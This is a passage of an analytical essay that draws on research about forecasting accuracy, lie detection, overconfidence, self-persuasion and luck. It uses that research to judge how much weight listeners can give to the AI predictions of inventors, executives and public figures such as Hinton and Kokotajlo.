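Intelligence is also linked to the accuracy of ordinary people's expectations about their own lives. Dawson (2025), in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, studied 3,946 people over 50 from a representative English sample who had estimated their chances of living to certain ages. According to SciTechDaily, Dawson compared their estimates with official life tables and took account of health, habits and inherited longevity. ScienceBlog gives the average error as 26 percentage points for people two standard deviations below average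 IQ and 12 for people two above. If the relationship is linear, each extra 15 IQ points goes with an error about 3.6 percentage points smaller. Two very clever people whose IQs differ by 7 or 8 points would then be expected to differ in error by less than two percentage points.

Dawson also used genetic variants associated with higher IQ, which people inherit more or less at random, and got the same result. In the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*, Dawson says that lower cognitive ability "may causally contribute" to biased judgments. But the study measured how closely people's estimates agreed with a life table, not who actually died, and people may know things about their own health that the table and the controls leave out. *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023) avoids this problem by comparing 36,312 British adults' expectations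 for their finances with what happened, year by year over a decade. People with lower cognitive ability tended to be too optimistic. So the link between intelligence and accuracy does appear in real outcomes, at least for events close to people's own experience, but AI forecasters have no equivalent of a life table to draw on.

### How past accuracy compares

Atanasov and Himmelstein gathered 89 correlations with forecasting accuracy from 16 papers. The median for measures that don't use past accuracy was 0.20, about the same as for intelligence in the Good Judgment Project. A person's accuracy on earlier or separate forecasts usually correlated more strongly with their accuracy on other forecasts.

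| Record | Correlation with the person's other results |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, random halves of each person's questions | 0.75 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, paid online workers | 0.54 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, volunteers | 0.36 |
| Good Judgment Project, leaderboard rank from one season to the next | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Good Judgment Project, market earnings rank from one season to the next | 0.25 and 0.18 |

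The same US agency ran a later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in 2018 and 2019. The highest figure, 0.75, comes from splitting each person's questions at random, so both halves cover the same period and level of effort. From one season to the next, people lose interest, get busier or face different kinds of questions. The rankings also gave people the median score on any question they skipped, which probably made the rankings less precise. AI Impacts reports a higher year-to-year figure, 0.65, for the project's forecasters. By either figure, a forecaster's record lost some of its value within about a year on similar questions. A technologist's correct prediction from 2012 is presumably even weaker evidence.

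A short record can be useful. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 of them on average. On the remaining questions, the two groups still differed in accuracy by more than half a standard deviation. A public figure's record of 15 precise, resolved predictions would be comparable evidence, provided that nobody had selected only the correct ones.

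Each year the tournament organisers put the top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that they are "partly discovered and partly created", because ability, motivation and a good working environment all contributed to their accuracy. A superforecaster might therefore be less accurate outside such a team.

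The project's prediction markets offer evidence on whether wealth signals forecasting skill. Some participants traded in these markets instead of stating probabilities, so their earnings reflected many bets on questions like the ones they would face next. Even so, their earnings ranks predicted the next season's results only about as well as a Raven's score predicts accuracy. A season's trading earnings were a noisier measure of skill than Brier scores over the same period, and a fortune from a single company is likely to be noisier still.

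Researchers have also tested whether intelligence still helps predict a forecaster's accuracy once a track record exists. Atanasov and Himmelstein used a statistical method that drops any variable that adds too little to a prediction. Intelligence stayed in the model, with a very small weight, when they left out all data on past accuracy, but it was dropped when they added accuracy on other questions. One team in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition made a similar comparison as questions resolved. Before any had resolved, test scores together with age, gender and education explained 11% to 14% of the differences in accuracy between people. By the time 20 had resolved, past performance, including how many forecasts people had made, predicted accuracy better, and in both seasons its advantage grew as more questions resolved.

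Intelligence is therefore a real but weak signal, and a listener who has a forecaster's scored record can nearly ignore it. Prominent AI forecasters seldom have such a record, so their intelligence should still count for something, though it rarely helps a listener choose between two of them.

### Credentials, fame and foxes

Listeners rarely know a forecaster's test scores. They see degrees, publications and media appearances, which predicted accuracy less well than intelligence did in the papers that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed. More education went with slightly better accuracy among volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (−0.13), but hardly at all among the paid workers (−0.03). In the Good Judgment Project, an advanced degree made no difference (0.01).

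Research success, as measured by the h-index, was little better as a signal of accuracy. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have been cited at least 20 times each. In two studies of forecasts about life sciences research, the h-index correlated with error at 0.00 and −0.15. In one of these studies, physicians who had worked on a clinical trial were slightly worse than independent observers at predicting whether the treatment would work, although the difference could have been due to chance. People who work on a project have better information about it, but they may also want it to succeed.

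In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters' ratings of their own expertise had a correlation of 0.00 with their accuracy. They rated themselves on each question, and some consistently gave higher ratings than others did.

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that more famous experts tended to be more overconfident. In the study, professionals forecast political events up to five years ahead. AI Impacts notes that many of them did worse than chance and that simple trend extrapolations beat them all. Tetlock measured the experts' fame by how often they advised policymakers, consulted for government or business, and gave interviews. Overconfidence correlated at 0.33 with this measure and at 0.26 with a count of media mentions. Perhaps journalists seek out people who sound sure, or perhaps attention makes people surer. The correlations suggest that a listener should move a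 famous person's probability some way towards the middle, especially if it is close to 0% or 100%. They don't show that famous experts know less than others, because they concern overconfidence and not accuracy as a whole.

Bold forecasts are not always a bad sign, however. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis, people whose first forecasts were further from even odds scored slightly better (−0.15). They received regular scores, which would have exposed unjustified confidence, whereas Tetlock's celebrities usually faced no such check.

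Tetlock's most famous finding is that thinking style correlated with calibration among the experts he studied, at about 0.3. Foxes, who know many small things and combine them case by case, were better calibrated than hedgehogs, who know one big thing and try to explain everything with it. Later tournaments did not reproduce this result. Mellers and colleagues asked volunteers whether they were more like a fox or a hedgehog, and the answers did not correlate significantly with accuracy (0.09). In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis, a ten-question version had a similar correlation (0.08).

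Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that people may now describe themselves as foxes because they know foxes are supposed to forecast better. Foxes may also forecast better than hedgehogs among professional experts but not among volunteers. If so, the difference could matter for technology prophets, who resemble Tetlock's experts more than the volunteers, and some of whom built a career on one big idea. Asking prophets whether they are foxes won't settle the question, so it makes more sense to look at what they do, such as whether they ever revise a forecast or mention evidence against it. Tetlock also values hedgehogs for the detailed theories and questions they produce, which foxes can test and combine. On that view, a prophet's arguments may deserve close attention even when the prophet's probability deserves little weight.

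### Questions that tournaments leave out

The Good Judgment Project's questions mostly closed within a year, and its organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. Many claims about AI concern events decades away, or probabilities far below 10%. AI Impacts points out that world politics seems somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead. Skill at forecasting other questions doesn't help with a question that nobody can forecast well.

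In Tetlock's study, experts who were well calibrated on short-term questions tended to be well calibrated on long-term ones (a correlation of 0.53), and calibration also carried over from an expert's own field to other fields (0.39). Forecasting skill therefore seems to be partly general. But "long-term" in that study meant several years, and the fields were all within world affairs. The evidence on technology is thinner, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, some of them about AI.

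Tournament forecasters are also unusual. The first year of the Good Judgment Project began with 1,593 participants, and Mellers and colleagues analysed only those who came back and kept forecasting, fewer than half that number. They were mostly American men who wanted to forecast and knew they would be scored. The paid workers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition were more varied, and most of the main results held for them too. But unlike many technology forecasters, participants in both tournaments had no company share price or campaign to protect.

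The volunteers could also learn from their mistakes, because they saw their Brier scores after each question closed. Mellers and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argue that people develop skill only if their environment is stable enough to learn from and they get chances to practise. Someone who predicts what AI will do in 2045 will wait about two decades for the first score.

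Atanasov and Himmelstein consider how organisers could identify skilled forecasters in a public tournament on existential risk with questions that run for up to 100 years. They expect past accuracy to be of little use early on, because too few questions will have resolved, and intelligence tests to be moderately useful. They think the best measure would be how close each person's forecasts are to the group's combined forecast. In the Good Judgment Project, even the closeness of people's first forecasts to the crowd's correlated at 0.52 with their accuracy on other questions, about twice the correlation for intelligence. This measure worked because the crowd was usually more accurate than most of its members.

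This measure favours people who agree with the majority, and Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that it may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views. It would have given Hinton a poor score when most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end.

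## Experiments on sincerity and confidence

Tournament forecasters have little reason to lie, because the Brier score rewards people who state what they believe. A chief executive or a campaigner on television is not scored this way, so listeners try to judge whether the speaker is sincere. Their judgement is useful only if they can recognise sincerity and if sincere speakers forecast better. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people can recognise sincerity, but much less research bears on whether sincere speakers forecast better, and most of it concerns how people come to hold sincere beliefs.

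### Judging honesty by manner

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports on how well people tell lies from truths, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 statements by strangers. Each statement lasted about a minute, and usually half were lies. The judges had no training, no polygraph and no chance to check anything. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

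Judges believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so by Bayes' rule, an impression of honesty multiplies the odds that a speaker is truthful by 61/53, or about 1.15. A listener who thought a forecaster 80% likely to be honest should raise that to 82% after an interview in which the forecaster seems honest.

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals were no better than laypeople at detecting lies in the same statements. People who saw a speaker without sound were right about 50% of the time, and people who read a transcript did about as well as people who watched with sound. Watching a forecaster therefore seems to add little to reading their words. Previous exposure to a speaker raised accuracy from about 52% to 56% in controlled comparisons, but across the whole literature, people with previous exposure were also more inclined to believe the speaker. Someone who has watched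 a famous inventor for years may be slightly better at catching the inventor's lies but also more likely to trust them.

Bond and DePaulo report that people's accuracy at detecting lies stays within a few points of 50%, and they answer critics who call laboratory lies trivial by noting that researchers have also studied murderers' lies and lies between lovers. They concede that experimenters remove most of the information people use in ordinary life. When people describe how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour. They usually say that it took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or other people. A listener who doubts a forecaster's honesty would do better to look at the forecaster's financial interests and earlier statements than at their face.

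Impressions of honesty also overlap with impressions of ability. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found a correlation of 0.59 between how incompetent people seemed and how often others judged them to be lying. So a listener who finds Hinton both brilliant and sincere may be counting much the same impression twice.

### Confidence and what listeners make of it

Confidence and sincerity are easy to confuse. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the probability that each of a set of stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments.

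Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that both advisers called the same number of the 24 stocks correctly, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. In the third experiment, the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls students thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone gave the name "confidence heuristic" to people's assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

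Trusting confident speakers makes sense if they sound sure only when they have good grounds. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that confidence and accuracy often rise together when experimenters let people express themselves naturally, though the link can be weak or absent. Confidence becomes a less reliable signal when advisers gain from sounding sure.

Listeners can revise their trust in a confident person if they find out that the person was wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on testimony that showed this. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one about a car accident. People at first found a confident witness more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they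 were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible. In two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney asked people to choose between opposing witnesses. People believed the witness whose confidence matched the facts, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices.

Sah and colleagues suspected that feedback explained why students had preferred the overconfident adviser in one set of experiments while people had punished overconfidence in the other. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each person received advice from one of four fictional advisers, who were either about 95% or about 30% confident and either right or off by at least two ten-pound bands. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after each estimate. Accurate advisers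 benefited from sounding confident, but confident advisers who were repeatedly wrong received low credibility ratings.

In a second study, feedback was either unavailable or costly. Confident advisers now swayed participants regardless of accuracy. The more confident an adviser sounded, the less interested participants were in buying data on the adviser's past performance, which would have shown whether the confidence was justified.

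Anyone listening to a forecast about AI in 2045 is in the same position as the people in that second study. Even after a forecast's date has passed, someone has to collect the forecaster's old predictions and score them, and few listeners will do that for a person who already sounds certain.

Competition for an audience seems to increase overconfidence. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident, and overconfidence helped them sell. Those who competed with other sellers were more overconfident than those the experimenters paired with a customer. Pundits similarly compete for interviews, which may help explain why Tetlock's more famous experts were more overconfident.

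Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation left little room for doubt. Advisers whose confidence varied from one forecast to the next also seemed more expert. But in one of Price and Stone's experiments, students who enjoy hard thinking were, if anything, more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Enjoying hard thinking may not protect people from overconfident advisers unless they also tend to question their first impressions.

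### How persuaders come to believe themselves

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, because others find a real belief more convincing than a pretence. If he is right, some people with a motive to mislead will pass any test of sincerity, because they believe what they say.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the idea on 288 people in Munich. Everyone took a 15-question version of Raven's matrices. The experimenters then told half of them that they could later earn €15 by persuading other participants, who played employers, that they had scored in the top two of their group of four. Before any persuading, everyone privately estimated their probability of being in the top two, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers.

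Half the people in groups of four are in the top two, so unbiased estimates of one's own chance of being there would average 50%. People with nobody to persuade gave an average of 57.8%, and people who expected to persuade someone gave 62.0%. The 4.2-point gap was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers left out one person with nobody to persuade who had answered 5%. They repeated the experiment with 400 people and found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

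The researchers also tested whether the extra confidence made people more persuasive. Before the interviews, they gave each persuader a hint about the result that was correct three times out of four, so chance made some people more or less confident than others who had done equally well. Each persuader then met an employer face to face and stated, in one sentence, a probability of being in the top two. Every extra point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 0.32 points, roughly half through the stated number and half through other channels, such as manner. At that rate, the gaps of 4.2 and 6.4 points would raise the estimate by only one or two points. When a persuader's confidence was unjustified, it moved the employer's estimate in the wrong direction.

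Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in a separate experiment and identified one way it arises. When participants could gather information about how well they had done, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news.

People like to think they scored well on a test, and professional persuaders argue about the world more than about themselves. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, therefore studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Organisers randomly assigned each debater to one side of a motion, on subjects such as the regulation of large technology companies, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, debaters were more likely to believe factual statements that suited their side. They were also more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win.

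These shifts were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour barely changed them, and raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce them. More experienced and successful debaters shifted less in their factual beliefs but just as much in their confidence. The effect was about 21% of the average in laboratory studies, so those studies probably overstate how much people persuade themselves.

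Someone who has sold AI chips or campaigned against AI for years has had far longer than the debaters' 15 minutes to absorb one side. But that person also chose the side, perhaps because of the evidence, whereas the debaters did not choose theirs. The experiments therefore support moving Huang's estimate of AI risk up a little and a full-time campaigner's down a little, but they don't show how large either adjustment should be.

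### Sincere and strategic optimism among stock analysts

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell a person who exaggerates on purpose from one who honestly believes too much. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) found a way to do it for stock analysts, who typically publish both a recommendation to buy or sell a company's shares and a forecast of its earnings. Analysts who are honestly too optimistic should err in the same direction in both. Analysts who want to attract small investors or please the company's managers have a reason to praise the shares but keep the earnings forecast modest, so that the company can easily beat it.

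Malmendier and Shanthikumar call the second pattern "speaking in two tongues." They found that it was common and its frequency was related to signs of conflicts of interest between analysts and investors. But the sincere optimists' recommendations were also too positive, so an investor who avoided every strategic analyst would still have received bad advice.

Li and Xing (2019) found in *The cost of speaking in two tongues* that analysts who used the strategy forecast less accurately for the companies concerned, though it helped them keep their jobs or avoid demotion. This is some evidence that insincerity goes with error. But forecasts that analysts shade on purpose will often miss for that reason alone, so the result is only weak evidence about whether sincere people have better judgement. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers had every reason to state their real beliefs, but their accuracy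 varied widely.

A listener can run a similar check on AI forecasters by comparing what they tell the press with what they tell investors, regulators or colleagues. If Coxon is right that executives who sound measured in public admit to fear in private, those executives fail this check. Consistency across audiences is a better sign of sincerity than a steady voice, because an insincere speaker has to give something up to stay consistent.

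### Acts that cost the speaker something

Giving up money is better evidence of sincerity than an honest manner, which liars can easily imitate, because few liars would give up a fortune to support a lie. For this reason, people often cite two departures from AI companies as evidence of sincerity. In May 2023 Hinton left Google after a decade there, saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. By his own account, the refusal put at risk shares worth at least 85% of his family's net worth.

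Kokotajlo's act is the stronger evidence. Hinton was 75 and might have retired soon anyway, so he probably gave up less by leaving. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares, but that does not weaken the evidence, because its strength depends on the loss Kokotajlo expected when he refused to sign.

Suppose that 9% of sincerely worried employees would take such a risk, compared with 1% of those only pretending to worry. Taking the risk then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 9, so a listener who thought sincerity 50% likely should raise that to 90%. An honest manner, with its factor of 1.15, would raise it to about 53%.

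If a forecaster gives up money to speak publicly, that largely rules out lying for the money. The forecaster could still be lying for other rewards, such as attention or the admiration of like-minded people, though these would have to outweigh the money. The forecaster could also be sincere but wrong, since a mistaken person may be just as willing to give up money for a belief.

Resignations also reveal little about the probability the person has in mind. Human extinction would be so bad that an employee might resign whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%. Resigning shows that the person is seriously concerned, but the accuracy of Hinton's or Kokotajlo's numbers has to be judged by their track records.

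Resignations can even mislead listeners about what insiders think. If 100 employees see the same evidence and form honest, normally distributed estimates of the danger, the most worried of them will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If that person resigns and gives interviews, the public hears an estimate far from the typical one. The opposite bias is also possible, because worried people may refuse to join an AI company, which would leave its staff more optimistic than equally informed outsiders. An anonymous survey of current and former employees would help listeners correct for both biases.

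### Sincerity and private information

Sincerity matters most when speakers know something that their listeners cannot check. Suppose a safety test inside an AI company gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the next model is dangerous and 10% if it is not. An outsider who thinks the model is 5% likely to be dangerous hears from an employee that the result was alarming. If the employee is honest, the report multiplies the outsider's odds of danger by 6, but if the employee is dishonest and would have raised the alarm whatever the result, the report adds nothing. The outsider's new estimate therefore depends heavily on how likely the employee is to be honest.

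| Chance that the employee is honest | Outsider's estimate that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 100% | 24% |

A sacrifice that raises the outsider's confidence in the employee's honesty from 50% to 90% therefore roughly doubles the outsider's estimate of danger, from 7% to 15%, while an honest manner would barely change it.

The direction of the speaker's interest also matters. Suppose instead that the employee owns shares in the company, and that a dishonest employee would always call the test reassuring. An alarming report can then come only from an honest employee, so the outsider should raise the estimate to the full 24%, however little they trusted the employee beforehand. A reassuring report deserves much less weight. If the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the employee is honest, a reassuring report should lower the estimate only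 from 5% to 3.7%.

All of this applies to reports of what someone has seen, such as Coxon's claim about executives' private fears. A listener who is sure Coxon is honest has most of what they need to accept that claim. Coxon's estimate of the danger goes beyond what Coxon has seen, because it also depends on how governments and rival companies will behave.

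## Data on forecasts by the wealthy and the inventive

People who grow rich or famous through technology have usually been right at least once about something most others doubted, such as a company nobody else wanted to invest in or a machine that colleagues thought impossible. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a success may be a sign of poor judgement, though listeners tend to take it as a sign of foresight.

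### Why people who overreact make the famous calls

The argument starts with the noise in forecasters' information. Early sales of a new product, for example, reflect both real demand and luck. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who sees spectacular early sales should attribute some of them to luck and predict a more ordinary result. Someone who relies on intuition will predict a sensation. Most such predictions fail, but when a sensation does occur, many of those who predicted it are people who often predict sensations.

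Suppose three people forecast the sales of many new products, and sales follow a bell curve. Before each launch, each person sees a signal equal to the product's actual sales plus a random error. For Clara and Dan, the errors have the same standard deviation as sales, so the best forecast is halfway between the average and the signal. Clara makes that forecast, but Dan uses the signal itself as his forecast. Eve has done better research, so her errors have half that standard deviation. Her best forecast is 80% of the way from the average to her signal, and she makes it. Call a product a sensation if its sales are more than two standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 44 launches.

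| Forecaster | Share of sensations predicted | Share of predicted sensations that happen | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara (weak information, sensible reaction) | 6% | 61% | 0.5 |
| Dan (weak information, overreaction) | 64% | 18% | 1.0 |
| Eve (good information, sensible reaction) | 40% | 72% | 0.2 |

Dan correctly predicts ten times as many sensations as Clara, and more than even Eve. But his average squared error is no smaller than if he had predicted average sales for every product. If Dan, Clara and Eve each represented a third of forecasters, 58% of those who had correctly predicted a sensation would be like Dan.

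But if nobody overreacted, Eve would be more than six times as likely as Clara to predict a sensation correctly, so a correct prediction would be good evidence of better information. Whether a famous correct prediction counts for or against a forecaster therefore depends on how many people overreact as Dan does.

### Bold forecasters in experiments and surveys

In two laboratory experiments, Denrell and Fang found results that fit their model. In an interview with the *Harvard Business Review*, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell attributes the wild predictions in the laboratory mainly to personality. People remembered participants for wild predictions that came true, although those participants were on average the worst predictors.

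The two researchers also compared three years of economists' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, taken from a *Wall Street Journal* survey, with what happened. One economist correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. The economists who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate.

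Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate forecaster in the last period of the data and one of the few who expected high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A post on Daily Speculations, a blog about financial markets, objects that the data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. It gives the study's main correlation as 0.53, between forecasters' average error and how often they correctly made extreme predictions (more than 20% above or below the average prediction). The post also argues that such a measure would produce this link by chance. That seems doubtful, because an extreme prediction that comes true normally lowers a forecaster's average error, so the link must come mostly from the same person's other forecasts. The objection to the short period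 is stronger, because all the economists faced the same surprises in only twelve quarters. Someone who always expected high inflation might look foolish in one three-year period and wise in the next.

Deaves, Lei and Schröder (2015), in *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance*, ran a larger test with more than 20,000 forecasts of the German stock market index, made by an average of 228 professionals a month between 2003 and 2010. People whose forecasts swung more widely had larger errors. This was not inevitable, since someone with perfect foresight would also make widely varying forecasts of a volatile market. The pattern held after excluding the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

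Ignoring the boldest people also improved the group's forecast. From February 2004, the average of all the forecasts explained about 1% of the variation in returns, measured against a naive benchmark. The figure rose to 4.4% when Deaves and colleagues dropped the 70% of people whose forecasts had varied most over the previous twelve months, and to 4.2% when they dropped the 30% with the worst recent errors. Knowing only how bold each person had been could therefore have helped a listener about as much as knowing their recent accuracy.

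Stock returns are almost unpredictable, however, so nearly everyone who makes a bold forecast about them is overreacting. Technology may be easier to predict. AI researchers have tended to underestimate AI, and people who expected faster progress may have had better reasons than Dan. Denrell and Fang's result also concerns rare, extreme outcomes, and Denrell does not extend it to everyone with a famous success. He thinks Nate Silver, who correctly forecast the winner in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election, is a good predictor because Silver's forecasts were much the same as other forecasters', only more precise.

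Denrell goes further in the interview, saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. The earlier example of 1,000 callers supports a weaker claim, because two independent hits raised the chance of skill from 1% to 27%. Denrell's claim would hold only if overreaction were common enough to cancel that gain, and three years of economists' forecasts can't establish that for founders or inventors.

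### When success feeds on itself

Early success attracts money, staff and attention, which make later success easier. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) illustrates this with two venture capital managers. Robin's fund backs a winner in its first three years, becomes well known, attracts many start-ups and does well again. Grace's fund backs no winners in its first three years and several in the next three. Both funds end up with the same value, but Grace chose her winners from a less promising pool.

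The model assumes that half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers succeed 60% of the time in the first period and unskilled ones 40%. After a success, these chances rise to 70% and 59.5%, so a second success is weak evidence of skill, and a manager who succeeds twice has a 64% chance of being skilled. After a failure, skilled managers succeed 50% of the time. If unskilled managers succeed 30% of the time after a failure, someone who fails and then succeeds has a 53% chance of being skilled. If they do so only 5% of the time, that chance is 87%, well above the 64% for two successes.

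Failure after early success can be especially strong evidence against skill where talent is useless without resources. In another version of the model, where early success helps skilled managers a great deal and unskilled managers only a little, a manager who succeeds and then fails has a 23% chance of being skilled, compared with 37% for one who fails twice.

Denrell and colleagues found effects like these in two sets of data. Canadian ice hockey players who reached the National Hockey League without being selected early for the country's junior league scored more points and earned more than those who had been selected. In an experiment on music downloads, among songs that ended with the same market share, those that started out unpopular were of higher quality than those that started out popular. The music result is more convincing because it can't be explained by greater motivation after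 a setback.

Hinton's work on neural networks looks more like Grace's record than Robin's. He succeeded after years in which many researchers considered the approach a dead end, and a weak researcher would probably have failed. A founder who raises billions for a new company because the last one made him famous looks more like Robin, and the new company's success should impress listeners less than the first one's did. Both comparisons are about skill at research or at building companies, and we can infer little from them about skill at forecasting AI's effects on the world.

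The same process inflates the largest fortunes. Denrell writes that, in his work with Chengwei Liu, the highest performers do not have the highest expected skill, because extreme success suggests that earlier success helped produce later success. Luck also explains much of what companies achieve. In Deloitte's *You should be so lucky*, one of the researchers involved describes a study of more than 25,000 companies over 45 years. Fewer than 350 of them, about 1.4%, had a record that the researchers could distinguish from chance, which took at least ten years in the top tenth.

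### Finance chiefs and founders

Senior executives make forecasts as part of their job, and many become rich. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market from chief financial officers over ten years. Each executive gave a range that was supposed to contain the market's return 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, the ranges would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%.

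The executives' thousands of forecasts cover only about 40 quarters of the same market, including a severe crash. Forecasting the stock market is also outside most finance chiefs' work. But those who gave overly narrow ranges for the market tended to do the same for their own company's prospects, which they knew much more about. Experience running a company is therefore a poor reason to trust the precision of an executive's forecast. Someone who hears an executive say that a technology will arrive in "two or three years" should probably assume a much wider range.

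Founders provide a better test of whether business success reflects foresight, because starting a company is a bet that the time is right. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), Gompers, Kovner and colleagues studied American founders backed by venture capital and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before did so again about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for first-time founders and for those who had failed before. Past success therefore helps predict future success, though most previously successful founders did not succeed again.

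Gompers and colleagues found that about half of the computer companies started in 1983 later went public, compared with fewer than a fifth of those started in 1985. Founders whose first company had started in a good industry and year tended to choose a good industry and year again. This is some of the best evidence that success in business can reflect an ability to predict when a technology will pay. These founders also did better than their industry peers with their next company, but the researchers think this may be partly because suppliers and customers commit more to a founder who already seems skilled.

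*Why Hindsight Can Damage Foresight* (Goodwin, 2010) describes a study in which Gavin Cassar and Justin Craig asked 705 Americans in the early stages of starting a business how likely they were to get it operating. The researchers later returned to 198 who had failed. Their median estimate had originally been 80%, but they remembered it as 50%. Successful founders may misremember in the other direction, recalling more confidence than they had, so a forecast deserves more weight if somebody wrote it down at the time.

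Luck can also make people sincerely confident. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research in which people predicted random events. Those who guessed correctly tended to credit skill, and the more they credited skill, the better they expected to do next. They also believed they could help others repeat their success. People who knew more about probability were more pessimistic overall but just as susceptible to this effect. A founder who grew rich partly by luck could easily give advice about the future in good faith.

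### Inventors who were told to stop

Most inventors never become famous. *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), by the economist Thomas Åstebro, tracks 1,091 inventions that independent inventors submitted to a Canadian programme for appraisal. Only 75 reached the market. Of those, 60% lost money, and six earned returns above 1,400%. Anyone who had invested in all 1,091 would have earned about 11.4% a year, more than a safe investment pays but less than early-stage venture capital funds have paid over the long run.

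The programme's appraisers were good at recognising failures. Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that only five of the 411 inventions given the lowest grade reached the market, and none of the five succeeded. *Inventor Perseverance After Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) found that about half of the inventors advised to stop kept spending time on their invention, and about three in ten kept spending money. The inventors were also more optimistic and more overconfident than the general public.

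Some inventors carry on because they enjoy the work, and others may knowingly accept a tiny chance of an enormous return, so carrying on is not always a forecasting mistake. But the appraisers predicted commercial failure better than the inventors, who knew their inventions best.

These results also suggest that famous inventors are disproportionately optimistic and stubborn, because someone who gives up at the first expert warning never becomes famous. Hinton was right to persist with neural networks, but an overconfident person would have persisted too. When forecasting AI, inventors are likely to exaggerate what the technology can do, which might lead them to overestimate both its benefits and its dangers.

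### Building a thing and predicting its future

Inventors know more than others about whether a machine can work, but they can be wrong about when. Even Wilbur Wright misjudged how soon people would fly. Whether people will adopt a machine and whether it will make money depend on prices, rivals, laws and habits that the inventor may never have studied.

Errors about a device's commercial prospects can outweigh good technical judgement. Suppose an inventor correctly gives a device a 90% chance of working. If it works, it has a 40% chance of finding enough buyers, and if it finds them, a 50% chance of earning back its cost. The overall chance that it earns back its cost is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18%. An inventor who gives the two commercial steps 80% each will put the overall chance at 58%, more than three times the correct figure.

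Hinton's estimate of the risk from AI also combines technical steps, where his knowledge helps, with social ones, where it may not. Listeners who hear only his overall figure of 10% to 20% can't separate the two, so they have reason to ask inventors for an estimate of each step.

### How selected successes change people's minds

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, found that people struggle to make these corrections for themselves, even when they know the examples were chosen to fit a story. They analysed bets by 1,317 online workers on whether a founder who had graduated from university or one who had dropped out was more likely to build a company worth over $1 billion.

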